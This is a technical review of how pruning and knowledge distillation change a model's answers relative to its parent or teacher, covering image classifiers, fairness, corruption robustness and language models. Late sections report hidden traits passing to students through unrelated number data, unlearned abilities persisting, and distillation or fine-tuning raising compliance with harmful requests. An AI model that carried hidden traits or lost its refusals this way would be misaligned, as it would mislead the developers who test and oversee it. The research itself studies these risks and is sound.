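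The PIE counts have no stated baseline, but the float16 row may supply one. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely alters a network's outputs. If Hooker and colleagues had converted their 30 unpruned networks, the vote should have changed on very few images, but it changed on 2,019. They write, however, that they trained a separate group of networks for each compression method and quantized networks only after training. Most of the 2,019 PIEs would then come from differences between two separately trained groups of 30 networks. If 2,019 is the baseline, pruning to 30 percent has no visible effect on the vote, pruning to 50 percent adds 174 images, and pruning to 90 percent adds about 3,100, or 6 percent of the test set.

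A close vote can also change easily. If 16 of the unpruned networks call a photograph a canoe and 14 call it a paddle, one network switching from canoe to paddle would make it a tie, and two would make it a PIE. Images that split the networks like this are hard to begin with, so PIEs will tend to be hard even where pruning has done little. Consistent with this, unpruned networks were 26 percent accurate on the PIEs found at 30 percent sparsity and 40 percent accurate on those found at 90 percent sparsity, compared with 77 percent on all images. Light pruning seems to change the vote mostly on images where it was already close, while heavy pruning also changes it on clearer ones.

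Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images, half of them PIEs, without telling them which were which:

| Description | PIEs (%) | Other images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Several objects | 59.2 | 39.5 |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6 | 8.9 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Corrupted, framed, or black and white | 13.7 | 14.4 |

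Many of the changed answers may therefore be harmless. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches its answer from "canoe" to "paddle" is scored as wrong, though a person would not consider the new answer a mistake. Atypical images are overrepresented among PIEs, as expected under the long-tail account, but so are badly labelled images, which need a different remedy.

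Later work has tested how much these findings depend on the method. *Input-Layer Starvation* identifies a removable fault in small intrusion detectors, but this fault is unlikely to explain the ImageNet results, because the pruning software that Hooker and colleagues used normally leaves the first layer unpruned. *As easy as PIE* (2025) applies the vote to language models. It also points out a problem with a 2023 variant by Holste and colleagues for classifiers that assign several labels at once. The variant ranks inputs by how well the two groups agree and counts the lowest 5 percent as PIEs, so it finds the same number no matter how much pruning has changed the classifier.

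### Errors by sex and age

The follow-up paper *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined how the extra errors from pruning were distributed across groups of people in CelebA. Blond men appear in 0.85 percent of the training images and blond women in 14 percent. Pruning to 95 percent sparsity raised the overall error rate from 5.3 to 6.6 percent. The table gives error rates before and after pruning, averaged over ten networks. A false positive is a person without blond hair whom the network classifies as blond, and a false negative is a blond person whom it classifies as not blond.

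| Group | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | All errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93 → 1.39 | 62.65 → 67.92 | 2.37 → 2.95 |
| Women | 4.12 → 4.39 | 19.09 → 26.78 | 7.15 → 8.92 |
| Younger people | 2.59 → 2.67 | 21.35 → 28.57 | 5.17 → 6.23 |
| Older people | 3.18 → 4.32 | 24.47 → 33.13 | 5.73 → 7.78 |
| Older men | 1.12 → 2.25 | 66.87 → 71.53 | 2.50 → 3.73 |

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues emphasize that the false positive rate rose by 50 percent for men and by 6 percent for women. In absolute terms, the increase for men was less than half a percentage point. The false negative rate rose more for women (7.7 percentage points) than for men (5.3). When both kinds of error are combined, men and women each had about 25 percent more errors than before.

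They argue that pruning does the most damage to rare groups such as blond men. But among men, false positives rose most steeply, and those are errors on men without blond hair, a much larger group. The networks already missed 63 percent of blond men before pruning, so that error rate had less room to rise. The evidence on age is stronger, because both kinds of error increased more for older people. The false positive rate for older men doubled.

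The same paper improves on the simple vote. If $b_i$ unpruned networks and $v_i$ pruned networks choose class $i$ for an image, its "taxicab" score is

$$d = \sum_i |b_i - v_i|$$

With 30 networks in each group, a shift from 16–14 to 14–16 scores 4, while a unanimous reversal scores 60. An auditor can start with the highest-scoring images and work down. The score can rank only images that someone has already collected, whereas an automated search can look for new ones.

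### Pruned networks and their own parents

Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks have no unpruned originals to compare them with, so their results describe only what pruning tends to do across many networks. An engineer who has pruned one network needs to compare it directly with the original. Liebenwein and colleagues compared each pruned version of a network with the original and, as a baseline, compared the original with an unpruned network they had trained separately.

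One test added random noise to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 times each, and counted how often two networks chose the same label. The pruned versions matched the parent clearly more often than the separate network did, but they matched it less often as more weights were removed.

Another test identified the pixels that drive a network's decision. An algorithm hid one pixel at a time, always the one that mattered least to the network's confidence, until only the most informative 10 percent remained. Across 2,000 images, the pixels that were enough for the parent to classify an image were also enough for its pruned versions, but not for the separate network. The parent could also classify images from the pixels that its pruned versions relied on. This no longer held at 98 percent sparsity, where the pruned network had also lost accuracy on ordinary images. An image with nine tenths of its pixels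 hidden is unlike anything in the training data, so two networks that respond to it in the same way probably have more in common than the ability to classify ordinary images correctly.

These pruned networks therefore differed less from their parents than freshly retrained copies would have. The main results come from three repetitions on ResNet-20, a small network.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, adds a control that the early studies lacked. Retraining changes a network even if no weights are missing, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy of the parent the same two rounds of further training as the pruned copies. The parent is a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and Zhang pruned it with Wanda. Accuracy comes from all 50,000 ImageNet test images and agreement from 5,000 of them:

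| Version after further training | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with parent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned copy | 81.6 | 90.0 |
| 30% sparsity | 81.7 | 90.6 |
| 50% sparsity | 81.6 | 90.4 |
| 70% sparsity | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| 90% sparsity | 61.5 | 65.1 |

The parent scored 83.7 percent. Up to 50 percent sparsity, all of the disagreement could come from the further training. Without the control, pruning to 50 percent sparsity would seem to have changed one answer in ten. Pruning adds about 2 percentage points of disagreement at 70 percent sparsity and about 25 at 90 percent.

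Some of the disagreement at 90 percent is unavoidable, because a network that is 22 points less accurate than its parent must disagree with it on at least 22 percent of images. The two networks disagree on 35 percent. The other 13 points had no net effect on accuracy and can include images where the pruned network corrected the parent, new errors that offset those corrections, and images that both networks got wrong in different ways.

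The further training here used a fairly high learning rate. At a tenth of that rate, an unpruned copy matched the parent's answers on 93.6 percent of images. The baseline therefore depends on the training settings, and a developer who retrains at a lower rate should expect fewer changed answers. Zhang also ran each recovery only once, so differences of half a point between rows may be noise.

Zhang's results confirm that pruning harms some classes more than others. When the network lost 70 percent of its weights and had no further training, its accuracy on American alligators fell from 92 to 48 percent, the largest drop among the 100 classes Zhang examined closely.

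### Corrupted images

A pruned network can match the original's accuracy on clean photographs and still do worse on photographs with fog or camera noise. Hooker and colleagues tested for this with ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test set with added blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. They report the loss in accuracy relative to the unpruned networks' accuracy on the same corruption. At 90 percent sparsity, the largest loss in their main text is 40.11 percent, for shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in low light), and the smallest is 7.73 percent, for changed brightness. The detailed results in their appendix differ. They show a 40 percent loss for impulse noise (which replaces scattered pixels), a 30 percent loss for shot noise, and a slightly smaller loss for elastic distortion than for brightness.

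Relative losses look larger where accuracy was low to begin with. On clean images the pruned networks lost 4.1 percentage points, or 5.3 percent in relative terms. The appendix allows the same comparison for twelve corruptions:

| Images | Unpruned (%) | 90% sparsity (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 72.6 | 4.1 |
| Brightness | 69.5 | 64.1 | 5.4 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 50.4 | 5.9 |
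| Frosted-glass blur | 40.9 | 36.9 | 4.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4 | 32.9 | 12.6 |
| Shot noise | 43.8 | 30.8 | 13.0 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 25.3 | 16.9 |

The other six corruptions, which include other kinds of blur and heavy file compression, lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points. So the pruned networks are much more sensitive than the originals to pixel noise, but at most slightly more sensitive to the other corruptions.

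Hooker and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. Pruning reduced accuracy by 60 percent in relative terms, but only from 0.89 to 0.36 percent, or from about 67 correct photographs to 27. The share of photographs with the right label among the network's top five answers fell from 7.6 to 4.5 percent, which is stronger evidence of a real loss.

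Liebenwein and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction and measured how much of a network they could remove before its accuracy suffered. They call this the prune potential. If $E_s(D)$ is the test error at sparsity $s$ on images of kind $D$, and $E_0(D)$ is the parent's error on the same images, then

$$P(D) = \max\{\,s : E_s(D) - E_0(D) \le \delta\,\}$$

They set the tolerance $\delta$ to half a percentage point. Suppose a parent misclassifies 8 percent of clean images. Its pruned versions misclassify 8.4 percent at 80 percent sparsity and 8.9 percent at 90 percent sparsity. Only the first is within the tolerance, so the prune potential for clean images is about 80 percent. If removing just 20 percent of the weights raises the error on noisy images from 30 to 31 percent, the prune potential for noisy images is below 20 percent.

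The table shows prune potentials for removing single weights and for removing filters, which are whole pattern detectors. The figures for corrupted images are averages over many corruptions.

| Network and dataset | Weights, clean (%) | Weights, corrupted (%) | Filters, clean (%) | Filters, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
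| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

When individual weights are removed, VGG16 and the wide ResNet have the same prune potential (the amount of pruning a network tolerates) on clean images. On corrupted images, VGG16's falls by 17 points and the wide ResNet's by only 2, so a test on clean images can't show how much pruning a network will tolerate on other data. ResNet-20's prune potential was close to zero under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, the same three corruptions that hurt Hooker and colleagues' networks most.

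A prune potential of zero means only that the error rose by more than half a point, so the harm may be small. Liebenwein and colleagues also measured the size of the rise, by taking the extra error that corruption causes in the pruned network and subtracting the extra error it causes in the parent. For ResNet-20, the difference reached about 2 points with weight pruning and 3 points with filter pruning, averaged over all corruptions. Some of that could come from the repeated retraining on clean images, since the parent trained only once.

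When Liebenwein and colleagues retrained ResNet-20 with nine kinds of corruption added to the training data, it regained much of its lost prune potential, even on kinds left out of training. For some of those, however, the prune potential remained low or varied a lot between runs. The left-out corruptions were also fairly similar to the ones used in training, because both sets contained noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

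Liebenwein and colleagues drew four guidelines from their results:

- Don't prune if unexpected changes in the data may occur in use.
- Prune moderately if you know some of the changes in advance.
- Prune fully only if you can account for all of them during training and pruning.
- Include altered images in the retraining data.

The size of the accuracy loss is a better guide to whether to prune than the possibility that the data will change. A loss of 2 or 3 points on corrupted images may be acceptable in a photo-sorting app and unacceptable in a car. A rule against pruning whenever the data might change would, taken literally, exclude almost any camera used outdoors.

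### Pruning methods that gain robustness

Diffenderfer and colleagues suspected that the choice of pruning method had caused the earlier losses. They trained five networks for each combination of six pruning methods, five architectures, and sparsities from 50 to 95 percent. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images altered by 15 types of corruption.

| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with unpruned networks |
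|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train fully, prune once, train a little more | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Prune in steps during training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, reset the surviving weights to their values early in training, train again, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Train, prune, restart the training schedule but keep the surviving weights, repeat | Moderately higher |
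| Edge-popup | Leave random weights untrained and search for the ones to remove | Higher |
| Biprop | Search as in edge-popup and reduce the remaining weights to two possible values | Higher |

On clean images, both rewinding methods matched or slightly beat the unpruned networks, while edge-popup and biprop sometimes fell slightly below them. To check that the result didn't depend on the particular corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of many frequencies to the images. For an eight-layer network at 80 percent sparsity, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it at many frequencies, by up to 10 points.

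This agrees with Hooker and colleagues, who used gradual magnitude pruning. The conflict with Liebenwein and colleagues is harder to explain. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained with the full original schedule, which is almost exactly learning-rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues found gains with that method, so the choice of method can't fully explain the conflict.

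Diffenderfer and colleagues also suggest that the earlier networks may have been too small. The wide ResNet, which barely lost prune potential, fits this idea, but VGG16 doesn't. More recent evidence also goes against a simple rule about size. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) tested four networks with one pruning method on 17 sets of distorted images and found that the smaller networks were generally more stable under pruning.

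The results may disagree partly because the studies use different measures. A pruned network can improve on average over 15 corruptions and still exceed the half-point tolerance on three of them. Diffenderfer and colleagues' gains may also come partly from extra training, because rewinding repeats the full training after every cut, while their unpruned networks were trained only once. An unpruned network with the same number of training rounds would be a fairer comparison.

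Their most striking result has a similar weakness. A wide ResNet at 96 percent sparsity reached 91.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, more than 2 points above an unpruned ResNeXt-29 trained with the same altered images. The pruned network started from a larger architecture, so the comparison shows that a pruned large network can be more accurate than an unpruned smaller one, but not that pruning made the large network more robust.

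Pruning often makes networks less robust, but other researchers have since found sparse or pruned networks that do well on unusual images. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) reports that networks kept sparse throughout training, at sparsities of 10 to 50 percent, can consistently beat ordinary networks on corrupted images and videos. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removes whole layers from four vision transformers and then trains only a new final layer. On two benchmarks that test a model across different domains, the pruned versions of two of the transformers beat the originals in most cases.

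None of these gains shows that a pruned network behaves like the original. Edge-popup and biprop start from random weights, so their networks have no trained original, and a new final layer replaces the one that produced the original's predictions. Where there is a trained original, a pruned network that is more accurate on foggy images must classify some of them differently. That helps an engineer who wants the best accuracy in fog, but one who has built safeguards around the original's known mistakes will have to recheck those safeguards.

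### Training the pruned network to keep its parent's answers

Ordinary retraining rewards a pruned network for matching the true labels and ignores what the parent would have answered. Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression*, added the parent's outputs to the training objective. Their most effective term penalizes the squared distance between the two networks' logits:

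$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z_{\text{pruned}}(x_i) - z_{\text{parent}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $x_i$ is one of them. Joseph and colleagues compared their method with an existing pruning method that already included a milder form of distillation. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the pruned network disagreed with its parent on 465 of 10,000 test images under their method and 1,903 under the existing one. Negative flips fell from 639 to 113. Accuracy was 68.9 percent, almost the same as the parent's, compared with 67.0 percent for the existing method.

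On ImageNet, they pruned a ResNet-50 whose accuracy was 76.01 percent. Their published accuracies and counts make it possible to work out roughly what kinds of changes occurred:

| | Existing method | Matching the parent's logits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.35 | 76.13 |
| Right to wrong | 1,185 | 500 |
| Wrong to right | about 1,355 | about 560 |
| One wrong answer to another | about 1,950 | about 830 |
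| All changed answers | 4,491 | 1,890 |

The existing method produced a network that was slightly more accurate than its parent, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have seen an improvement. But the network got 1,185 answers wrong that the parent had got right. Matching the logits prevented more than half of these negative flips, though accuracy was about 0.2 points lower than with the existing method. A third version that combined the logits with the true labels had the highest accuracy, 76.48 percent, but changed 2,911 answers.

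The technique didn't always work. On CIFAR-10, a ResNeXt-164 trained only to match logits disagreed with its parent on 576 images and was less accurate than one trained with the existing method, which disagreed on 472. Adding the true labels reduced the disagreements to 462. Using both labels and logits kept all six CIFAR-10 networks closer to their parents than matching logits alone, but the reverse was true for all four networks on CIFAR-100. Joseph and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a developer would have to try both.

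Joseph and colleagues also pruned a network that marks abnormal tissue in brain scans, to 81 percent sparsity. Training the pruned network to match the parent's logits, instead of on labels alone, cut the number of pixels on which it disagreed with the parent from 38,373 to 22,988. Only about 2,400 of the 15,400 disagreements removed had been negative flips. Since each pixel is either normal or abnormal, the label-trained network must have been right and the parent wrong on the rest. The standard score for overlap with the hand-drawn outlines still rose, from 0.82 to 0.86, so whether the change looks worthwhile depends on whether it is judged by the pixel counts or the overlap score.

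Zhang's more recent results suggest a limit to how much this kind of training can recover. At 70 percent sparsity, training on the parent's probabilities instead of the true labels raised agreement with the parent from 87.8 to 90.7 percent, slightly above the 90.0 percent of the unpruned copy trained on labels. At 90 percent sparsity, agreement rose only from 65.1 to 67.0 percent.

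## Experiments on distilled students

A distilled student can differ more from its teacher than a pruned network does from its parent, because a pruned network usually starts as an edited copy, while a student often starts from random weights and learns about its teacher only through the teacher's outputs. Distilled image classifiers disagree with their teachers on many inputs, even when both have the same size and similar accuracy. Distilled language models can pick up traits not mentioned in their training data and lose some of the safety training they had before distillation.

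### How closely students copy their teachers

Stanton and colleagues first tested a case in which copying should be easy. They trained LeNet-5, a small network, on only 200 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that it would still make mistakes. Its accuracy was 84 to 86 percent. A second LeNet-5 then learned from the first one's outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 images of handwritten characters from a related dataset. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99 percent of the test images. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15 percent of them, the student must have reproduced nearly all of its mistakes.

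The same procedure worked much less well for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Teacher and student again had the same architecture, a setup known as self-distillation, so a perfect copy was possible. Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images from an image generator to the student's training data. Agreement between student and teacher on test images rose with the number of added images but stayed below 80 percent. With few or no added images, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which a perfect copy could not be, and it lost this advantage as it came to match the teacher more closely.

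Photographs from ImageNet and film reviews from the website IMDB gave similar results. Some of the teachers were ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks:

| Dataset | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 88.4 |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
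| IMDB | 5 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 |

With a single network as teacher, the ImageNet student was half a percentage point more accurate than its teacher but gave a different answer on 14.5 percent of the images. The film reviews are either positive or negative, so whenever student and teacher disagree on one, exactly one of them is right. The single-teacher figures imply that the student was wrong and the teacher right on about 6.3 percent of the reviews, and the reverse on about 7.3 percent, for a net gain of one percentage point in accuracy.

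Stanton and colleagues compared these numbers with those of a second student, which had an unrelated teacher. On CIFAR-100, this student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did, so most of the agreement came from what any student would learn from the task. Liebenwein and colleagues' pruned networks, however, matched their parents clearly more often than a separately trained network did. A developer who replaces a teacher with its student should be prepared for almost as many changed answers as with an unrelated student.

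### Why students fall short of a copy

A lack of capacity can't explain the gap in self-distillation, and making students twice as deep raised their agreement with ensemble teachers by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Stanton and colleagues tested two other explanations. The student might match its teacher on the training images without learning enough to match it on other images, or it might fail to do so even on the training images.

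If the choice of training images were the main problem, more varied images should increase agreement between student and teacher. A student distilled from an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks agreed with the ensemble on 84.5 percent of CIFAR-100 test images when training used ordinary cropping and mirroring. The best alternative, blending pairs of images, raised agreement to 86 percent. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of digits lowered it.

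Stanton and colleagues also split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teachers on one half only. Students that learned from the other half agreed with the teachers more often than students that reused the teachers' images, but were less accurate. Students that used both halves had the best results, but changing the data closed little of the gap between students and teachers, and agreement still reached only about 85 percent.

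The second explanation has better support. ResNet-56 students matched a single teacher almost perfectly on the training images when these were only cropped and mirrored in the ordinary way. Agreement on the training images fell to 95 percent when 50,000 artificial pictures were added, and to about 60 percent with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and color changes. Yet this combination led to better agreement on test images than some milder changes. Students seem to need many varied examples to learn how a teacher behaves, but those examples also make the teacher harder to match.

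Longer training helped only a little. A smaller student, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000. Agreement improved dramatically only when the student started close to the teacher's finished weights. Stanton and colleagues mixed those weights with random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

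With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student converged to a solution that disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100 percent. Starting students from the teacher's initial weights did not help. They agreed with the teacher on 77.1 percent of test images, compared with 77.2 percent for students that started from new random weights.

This matters for developers who, like Mistral, prune a parent model and then distill from it. Their students start from the parent's weights, so they may copy it more closely than students that start from random weights. Heavy pruning probably removes much of this advantage, since Zhang's vision transformer remained very different from its parent at 90 percent sparsity, even after training on the parent's probabilities.

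### Whether a closer copy is a better student

Stanton and colleagues found that in self-distillation, students that matched their teacher more closely could be less accurate. When the teacher was a much more accurate ensemble, closer matches tended to be more accurate. Two studies from 2025 reached conflicting answers to the question.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical students, one on a teacher's probabilities and the other on ordinary labels. They varied how much of the teacher's training data the students could use. The results for CIFAR-100 were:

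| Share of the data (%) | Accuracy with labels (%) | Accuracy with distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.4 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 35.4 | 60.8 |
| 20 | 53.2 | 69.9 |
| 40 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| 100 | 74.4 | 76.5 |

The benefit depended on the probabilities the teacher assigned to the wrong classes. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, without a teacher, added only about half a point at every data size. Across datasets and data sizes, the students that gained the most accuracy over their counterparts trained on labels also gained the most agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that matching the teacher may account for much of the benefit of distillation, although no student matched it perfectly.

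Part of this link is arithmetic, because accuracy limits agreement. With 10 percent of the data, the label-trained student can agree with a network trained on all the data on at most 61 percent of test images. Distillation raises this limit to 86 percent. Any other method that made the student as accurate would probably also bring it closer to an accurate teacher. Comparing the student with one distilled from an unrelated teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of greater accuracy from the effect of learning from a particular teacher.

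Another of Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments shows that a student can benefit from a teacher without copying it closely. They took a network trained on general photographs and retrained only its last layer to recognize car models. This teacher was 55.0 percent accurate, but its student reached 73.8 percent, while a student trained on labels reached 70.2 percent. Given the gap in accuracy, the distilled student must have disagreed with its teacher on at least 18.8 percent of the images.

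Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tests of mathematics, common sense and instruction following. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved performance in mathematics by 10.4 percent for the smallest Qwen model but by only 0.2 percent for the largest student. The researchers measured how often student and teacher agreed on final answers and, separately, how much the wording of their worked solutions overlapped.

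Neither measure predicted how well distillation worked. Only two of the 14 correlations between agreement and performance were statistically significant, and both were negative (−0.63 and −0.37, on two sets of arithmetic problems). The correlations between overlap in wording and performance were all weak. The students still depended on their teachers. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's logits, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.9 to 5.9 percent.

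The two studies compare different quantities. Lanzillotta and colleagues relate a change in agreement to a change in accuracy, in students with the same architecture as their teacher. They also vary the amount of data so widely that both changes can be large. Ramesh and colleagues relate the level of agreement after distillation to student performance, which in their correlations seems to mean the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. (It falls as students get larger, which would be odd for raw scores.)

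Ramesh and colleagues also pool students of several sizes. A large student may gain little from distillation yet agree with its teacher because both are usually right, while a small student may gain a lot and still disagree more often. Pooling them can therefore produce a weak or negative correlation between agreement and gain, even if each student would have benefited from copying its teacher more closely.

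### Unfamiliar data and groups of people

A student can match its teacher on ordinary test questions by using a shortcut. Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and most of the contradictions in its training data contain the word "not". A model that only looks for "not" will do well on similar data and badly where the pattern doesn't hold. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) examines how compressed language models use such shortcuts and how they perform on out-of-distribution data. A good teacher may offer limited protection, because where the shortcut works, a student that uses it can give the same answers as a teacher that relies on the sentences' meaning, which leaves training little error to correct.

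Distillation can also change how a model treats groups of people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, cite earlier work in which a student showed more gender bias than its teacher.

*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a fairness task in which a model had to decide whether the correct answer to a question that mentions groups of people depends on a real difference between them, and explain its decision. For example, a religious body may prefer a member of its own faith as its director of religious education, but ethnicity is irrelevant to hiring a software engineer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally made the right decision 39.0 percent of the time, and only 11.3 percent of the time on questions where the groups should receive the same treatment. After it was trained on a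 larger model's explanations, these figures rose to 68.2 and 71.6 percent.

After distillation, the student's explanations were more harmful than before on 435 of 1,624 test questions (26.8 percent), often because they no longer pointed out a harmful assumption. The teacher's explanations had the same kinds of problems on only 2.0 percent of questions, so direct copying can explain few of the student's problems.

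The 26.8 percent includes only explanations that got worse, and Pan and colleagues don't report how many got better. The original model also gave no usable answer to about 27 percent of the questions, so it had fewer chances to write something harmful. Distillation is not the only possible cause, because fine-tuning on the correct decisions alone also raised the toxicity of the explanations.

Further training on safer explanations reduced the 435 cases to 119. But this training appears to have used the same test questions on which Pan and colleagues found the problems, so the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

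### Traits and abilities that tests can miss

Two models can agree on every test question and still differ in ways the test doesn't measure. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The data didn't mention cats, but some students named the cat as their favorite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model.

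Cloud and colleagues did not see such traits pass between models built on different base models. This fits Stanton and colleagues' mixing experiment, in which students copied a teacher closely only if they started near its weights. A student from another model family should therefore be less likely to pick up hidden traits from its teacher than a student made by pruning the teacher.

The cause is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, students may not inherit traits this way when all their weights are trained.

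Distillation can also fail to pass on abilities that are suppressed in the teacher. Unlearning is training meant to remove an ability from a model, but it often only suppresses the ability, and a little more training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used three unlearning methods to remove either Korean or multiplication and division from models, then distilled those models into students that started from random weights. The students performed as poorly as their teachers on the removed ability but relearned it substantially more slowly.

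The teachers' outputs showed little of the suppressed ability, so the students could copy little of it. A teacher and its student may therefore perform alike in ordinary use and differ only when someone trains them further. This difference is useful if the suppressed ability is dangerous, but it also means that matching outputs don't guarantee that two models will respond alike to fine-tuning. A student made by pruning keeps part of its parent's weights, so it may keep more of what unlearning failed to erase.

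### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new data are harmless, so if a student refuses less often after distillation, this doesn't show that distillation itself was the cause. To test that, researchers need to compare distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. They also need to compare the student with its own earlier state, not just with its teacher, because it may have been less safe than the teacher before distillation.

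Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, included the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. They took three small chat models and trained them on harmless instructions, either with a larger model from the same family as teacher or without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied on two sets of tests:

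| Student and test | Before training (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

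Distillation and ordinary fine-tuning both increased compliance in every case. Distillation increased it more than fine-tuning did in three cases and slightly less in the other three. The largest difference, 17 points for Llama on HarmBench, shrank to about 4 points when Budathoki and colleagues used other measures of the distance between student and teacher. With those measures, distilled Gemma complied with 38 to 41 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 53 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The results give little reason to think that distillation generally weakens refusals more than other training does.

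The format of the training data often mattered more. Chat models normally receive text in a template whose markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. The models in the table were trained with this template. When Gemma learned from its teacher on the same instructions without the markers, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose only from 16.0 to 19.2 percent, but it also improved much less at following ordinary instructions.

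That apparent safety depended on the test format. Budathoki and colleagues had tested with the chat template. When they also removed the template from the test, the Gemma student that had trained without it complied with 41.0 percent of the requests, compared with 19.9 percent before distillation. A developer who tested only in the usual chat format would have missed much of the damage.

Comparing the student with its teacher can lead to yet another conclusion. The larger Gemma model complied with 12.1 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests before it was fine-tuned with the chat template and 46.4 percent afterwards. The distilled student complied with 51.4 percent, which is far from the original large model but close to the fine-tuned one. This doesn't prove that the student inherited its compliance, since the same instructions could have weakened refusals in each model separately. For Llama,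 the larger model went from 13.3 to 16.4 percent and the student from 26.7 to 30.9 percent, so most of the gap between them existed before distillation.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make students safer through distillation. They fine-tuned three students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages, then tested them on 3,150 other requests. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe replies to 3.1 percent of the test requests.

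| Student | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after training on all replies (%) | Unsafe after training on simple refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma started 1.9 points from its teacher and ended 18.5 points away. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, the increases for Gemma and Qwen remained, but the one for Llama was not statistically significant.

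In about a third of its replies, the teacher carefully discussed a sensitive subject without giving harmful help, rather than simply refusing. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and reduced Gemma's increase from 16.6 to 7.0 points. The students may have learned to discuss sensitive subjects without learning the judgment that kept the teacher's replies safe. But the set of simple refusals was smaller, so some of the improvement could be due to less training.

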